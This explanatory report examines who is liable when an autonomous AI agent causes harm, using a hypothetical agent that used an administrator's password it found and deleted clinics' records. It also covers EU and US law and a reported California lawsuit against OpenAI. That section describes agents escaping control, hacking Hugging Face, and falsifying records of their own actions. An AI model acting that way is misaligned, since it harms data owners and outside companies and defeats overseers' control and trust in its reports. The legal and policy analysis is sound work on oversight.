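The developer knew most about the model but had never heard of the clinics, while the deployer knew the database but could not inspect the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in knowledge in a real product, HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and its customers can't see how the underlying model behaves.

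The deployer could have prevented this loss most cheaply. Some US courts treat a party as negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. If an agent like this one destroys data on one night in 2,000, at a loss of €200,000, the expected loss is €100 a night. If a restricted account and a separate backup cost €5 a night and prevent 90% of that loss, they save €90, so going without them is negligent. Paying someone €300 to watch the agent all night would cost more than it could save, so leaving the agent unattended is not negligent by this test.

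If 10,000 of a developer's customers run similar agents every night, their expected losses total €1 million a night, and a change to the model that halved those losses would save them an average of €500,000 a night. But the developer has little financial reason to make that change if its contracts leave the losses with its customers.

### Why unattended work blurs fault

To win a negligence claim, the clinics would generally have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused a kind of harm that person could have foreseen. How much control each party had affects how much care a court can expect of it.

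Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. After the Replit accident of 2025, any software company should have known that a coding agent might delete live data, though hardly anyone would have predicted that a full disk would lead an agent to an administrator's password. Courts usually ask about the general type of harm, which favours the clinics. But an agent that makes hundreds of choices overnight can also cause a type of harm that nobody had considered.

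Nobody was in control at 2 a.m., because the programmer was asleep, the deployer had set the permissions months earlier, and the developer had finished training the model even before then. A court therefore has to look for fault in earlier decisions, each of which may have seemed reasonable at the time. The law firm Steptoe also points out in *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* that liability rules typically assume clearly defined roles, which decentralised and adaptive systems do not have.

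Causation is harder still, because a model chooses its output partly at random and might not delete the data a second time. Suppose the clinics argue that the developer should have added an instruction never to use passwords the agent finds. An investigator restores the system to its state at midnight and runs the agent 50 times without the instruction and 50 times with it. The agent deletes the records in 30 runs without it and 12 with it. The chance that the missing instruction made the difference is roughly

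(30 − 12) / 30 = 60%

Many courts require a cause to be more likely than not, so 60% would be enough. If the agent deleted the records in 20 runs with the instruction, the figure would be 33% and the claim would probably fail, even though leaving out the instruction had raised the risk by half. The formula assumes that the instruction never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened. The investigator would also need a detailed log, a copy of the system and the same version of the model, none of which the clinics have.

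### The reviewer who takes the blame

The software company's policy makes the programmer responsible for reviewing everything the agent does. That night the agent ran 1,400 commands, which would take 7.8 hours to read at 20 seconds each. Approving them one at a time would not help much, given the approval fatigue that Anthropic describes.

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe the position of a human operator in a highly automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

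A reviewer can also deserve the blame. It would be fair to hold the programmer responsible if they had received an alert at midnight about the administrator's password and dismissed it. Responsibility depends on whether the person had the information, time and authority to act. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer with authority to decide, a clear trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, but the software company has only named a reviewer.

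Employers usually have to pay for damage their employees negligently cause at work, so the programmer is more likely to be fired than to have to pay €200,000. But blaming the programmer could still keep the company from fixing the permissions that made the deletion possible.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Six measures matter most here, though one of them never became law:

| Measure | Who owes what to whom | Status |
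|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Providers owe deployers a system that people can oversee, and deployers must assign competent overseers | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, and their Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models must manage serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Rules enforceable since August 2026; the code is voluntary |
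| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have helped victims obtain evidence from AI providers and prove causation | Withdrawn in October 2025 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers, owe compensation to people whom defective products harm | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers owe the public a safety framework and the state reports of critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
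| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers owe similar duties to New York | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The duties depend on how an agent is used. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, an agent that summarises internal documents may carry few duties, while one that screens job applicants may be high-risk. Removing duplicate records is probably not a high-risk use, so the Act's human-oversight rules would not cover the clinics' case even after they start to apply.

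For high-risk systems, *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the system's level of autonomy. *Article 26* requires deployers to give overseers competence, training, authority and "the necessary support", and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A company that assigned a programmer a day's reading but no time to do it would probably breach the duty to support overseers. The Act offers some protection against moral crumple zones because it places these duties on organisations.

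Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) define as the tendency to over-rely on AI output. But awareness won't give a reviewer more time, and a stop button is little use if nobody is monitoring the system.

These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

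The rules for general-purpose models can apply to the developer in the clinics' case sooner. Whether a model poses "systemic risk" can depend partly on its autonomy and use of tools, and developers of models that do must manage risk and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties and explicitly covers autonomous abilities and use in agents. A single deleted database might not be serious enough to report, and a report to the AI Office would not give the clinics any right to compensation. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

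*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of agents also have duties under other laws, including the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR applies to the clinics' case because patient records are personal data. The software company must tell the clinics about the loss without undue delay, and the clinics generally have 72 hours to notify the regulator.

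The revised Product Liability Directive is the main EU law that provides compensation for harm caused by AI agents. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was at fault. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) explains that the directive covers stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the developer of a model inside an agent. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* made the rules start a day earlier, so they cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

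But the directive gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, according to the European Parliament's summary, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The clinics therefore cannot claim for their records. A patient might have a claim if a dentist injured them because the record of an allergy had disappeared. The court would then have to decide whether the defective product was the appointment system, the agent or the model.

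The AI Liability Directive would have been open to companies too. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have made claims easier to prove and let courts ask AI providers for evidence and, in certain cases, presume causation. The Commission abandoned it in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The directive would have given the clinics only limited help. They would still have had to prove fault, the power to order evidence covered only high-risk systems, and for other systems a court could presume causation only if proof was excessively difficult.

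SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with much larger dangers. SB 53 covers autonomous agents, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. But the risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation, so victims get nothing directly.

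Bengio and colleagues observed in November 2025 that the few governance frameworks for general-purpose AI focused largely on transparency and risk assessment. That is still mostly true, so the clinics would have to rely on their contract and claim against the software company. The company would pay up to any limit in the contract and might then try to recover the money from the developer. If the developer's terms exclude such losses, the software company bears them, or the clinics do if the company can't pay.

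### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

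Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately removed safeguards while testing them, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also cites the company's warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks, which go back almost ten years.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The reply may hurt its case on foreseeability, because a problem every lab knows about is easier to foresee. But Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack, so they don't show what the industry knew beforehand. Better evidence comes from May and June, when OpenAI's staff saw agents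 using improvised message boards. That made some kind of escape foreseeable, and arguably an attack on an outside company too, since these agents had been told to hack.

The state's use of OpenAI's warnings could discourage other companies from publishing theirs. Courts can reduce that danger by also treating a failure to look for risks as a fault, so that companies can't protect themselves by staying silent.

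The case may not settle much for victims such as the clinics. The state is not suing for negligence, so the court could rule without deciding what a private claimant must prove. The court also won't have to divide responsibility among several companies, because OpenAI built the model, ran the agents and set their task.

California wants OpenAI to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer the company allegedly misled. California also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), and these may matter more than the money.

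### What agent developers publish

Anyone trying to establish fault needs to know how an agent was tested and what it did. Staufer and colleagues looked for this information on 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025:

| Published information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A safety framework that applies to the agent | 15 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
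| Stable technical details by which websites can recognise the agent | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

In the AI Agent Index, 135 of the 240 safety entries were blank. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in just one. Of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, only 4 had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the index's website.

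The missing system cards matter because the model's own card would not show how the clinics' agent behaves when it has access to a shell, a database and an administrator's password. Missing records also matter, and for many of the business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. There was no documented way to stop four agents that work autonomously.

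The Index covers only public information, so some companies may do more than it records. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The figures are also a year old.

### Who should pay, and who should keep records?

One proposal is strict liability for developers, which would make them pay for harm their models cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. Clinics would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model they can't inspect, and the developer would have a reason to make the change worth €500,000 a night. The main objection is that the developer did not leave the password in the settings file, and if it always paid, deployers would have less reason to spend €5 on precautions that save €90. Reducing the payout when a deployer has been careless would meet much of this objection, but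 courts would then have to decide who was at fault again. Strict liability might also keep small developers out of the market, and it is hard to apply to models that anyone can download and modify.

Duties on deployers make the party that sets the permissions responsible. They suit the clinics' case well, because a restricted account would have prevented the loss. They work less well when the fault lies in the model, and small companies may respond by writing policies they don't follow. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

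Mandatory insurance would help when the responsible company can't pay. If the software company had only €50,000, the clinics would recover at most a quarter of their loss. With 250 runs a year, the company's expected loss is 250 × €100 = €25,000 a year, so an insurer would charge at least that much. The restricted account and separate backup would cost €1,250 a year and cut the expected loss to €2,500, so the insurer would have good reason to require them. But insurers have little data from which to estimate these risks, and many losses may occur at once. Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one faulty update could lead to claims from thousands of customers in the same week.

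Agent identifiers would let the owner of a website or server find out whose agent had visited. Hugging Face had to announce the July attack without knowing who was behind it. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the Index that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Identifiers work best for agents that follow the rules, because an agent that breaks out of its sandbox and uses stolen passwords will probably not sign its requests. A website could still treat unsigned visitors with more suspicion. Identifiers could also help companies track what people do through their agents.

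Activity logs would help the clinics more, because without them nobody can reconstruct or rerun what the agent did that night. The scaffold should write the log to a place the agent can't change, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own actions. Detailed logs contain confidential data, in this case patients' records, so the company would have to limit who can read them. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short if a client discovers missing data late.

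Incident reporting would let other companies learn from the deletion before their own agents did the same thing. Current reporting thresholds are too high for this. Engineers can learn much the same about loose permissions from an accident that costs €200,000 as from one that costs €200 million, and small accidents are presumably far more common. But companies may report less if every report can become evidence against them. US aviation partly solves this with a confidential system, run by NASA, that gives some protection from penalties to people who report unintentional mistakes. A similar system for AI agents could protect the report while letting courts see the underlying logs, so the clinics could still prove their case.
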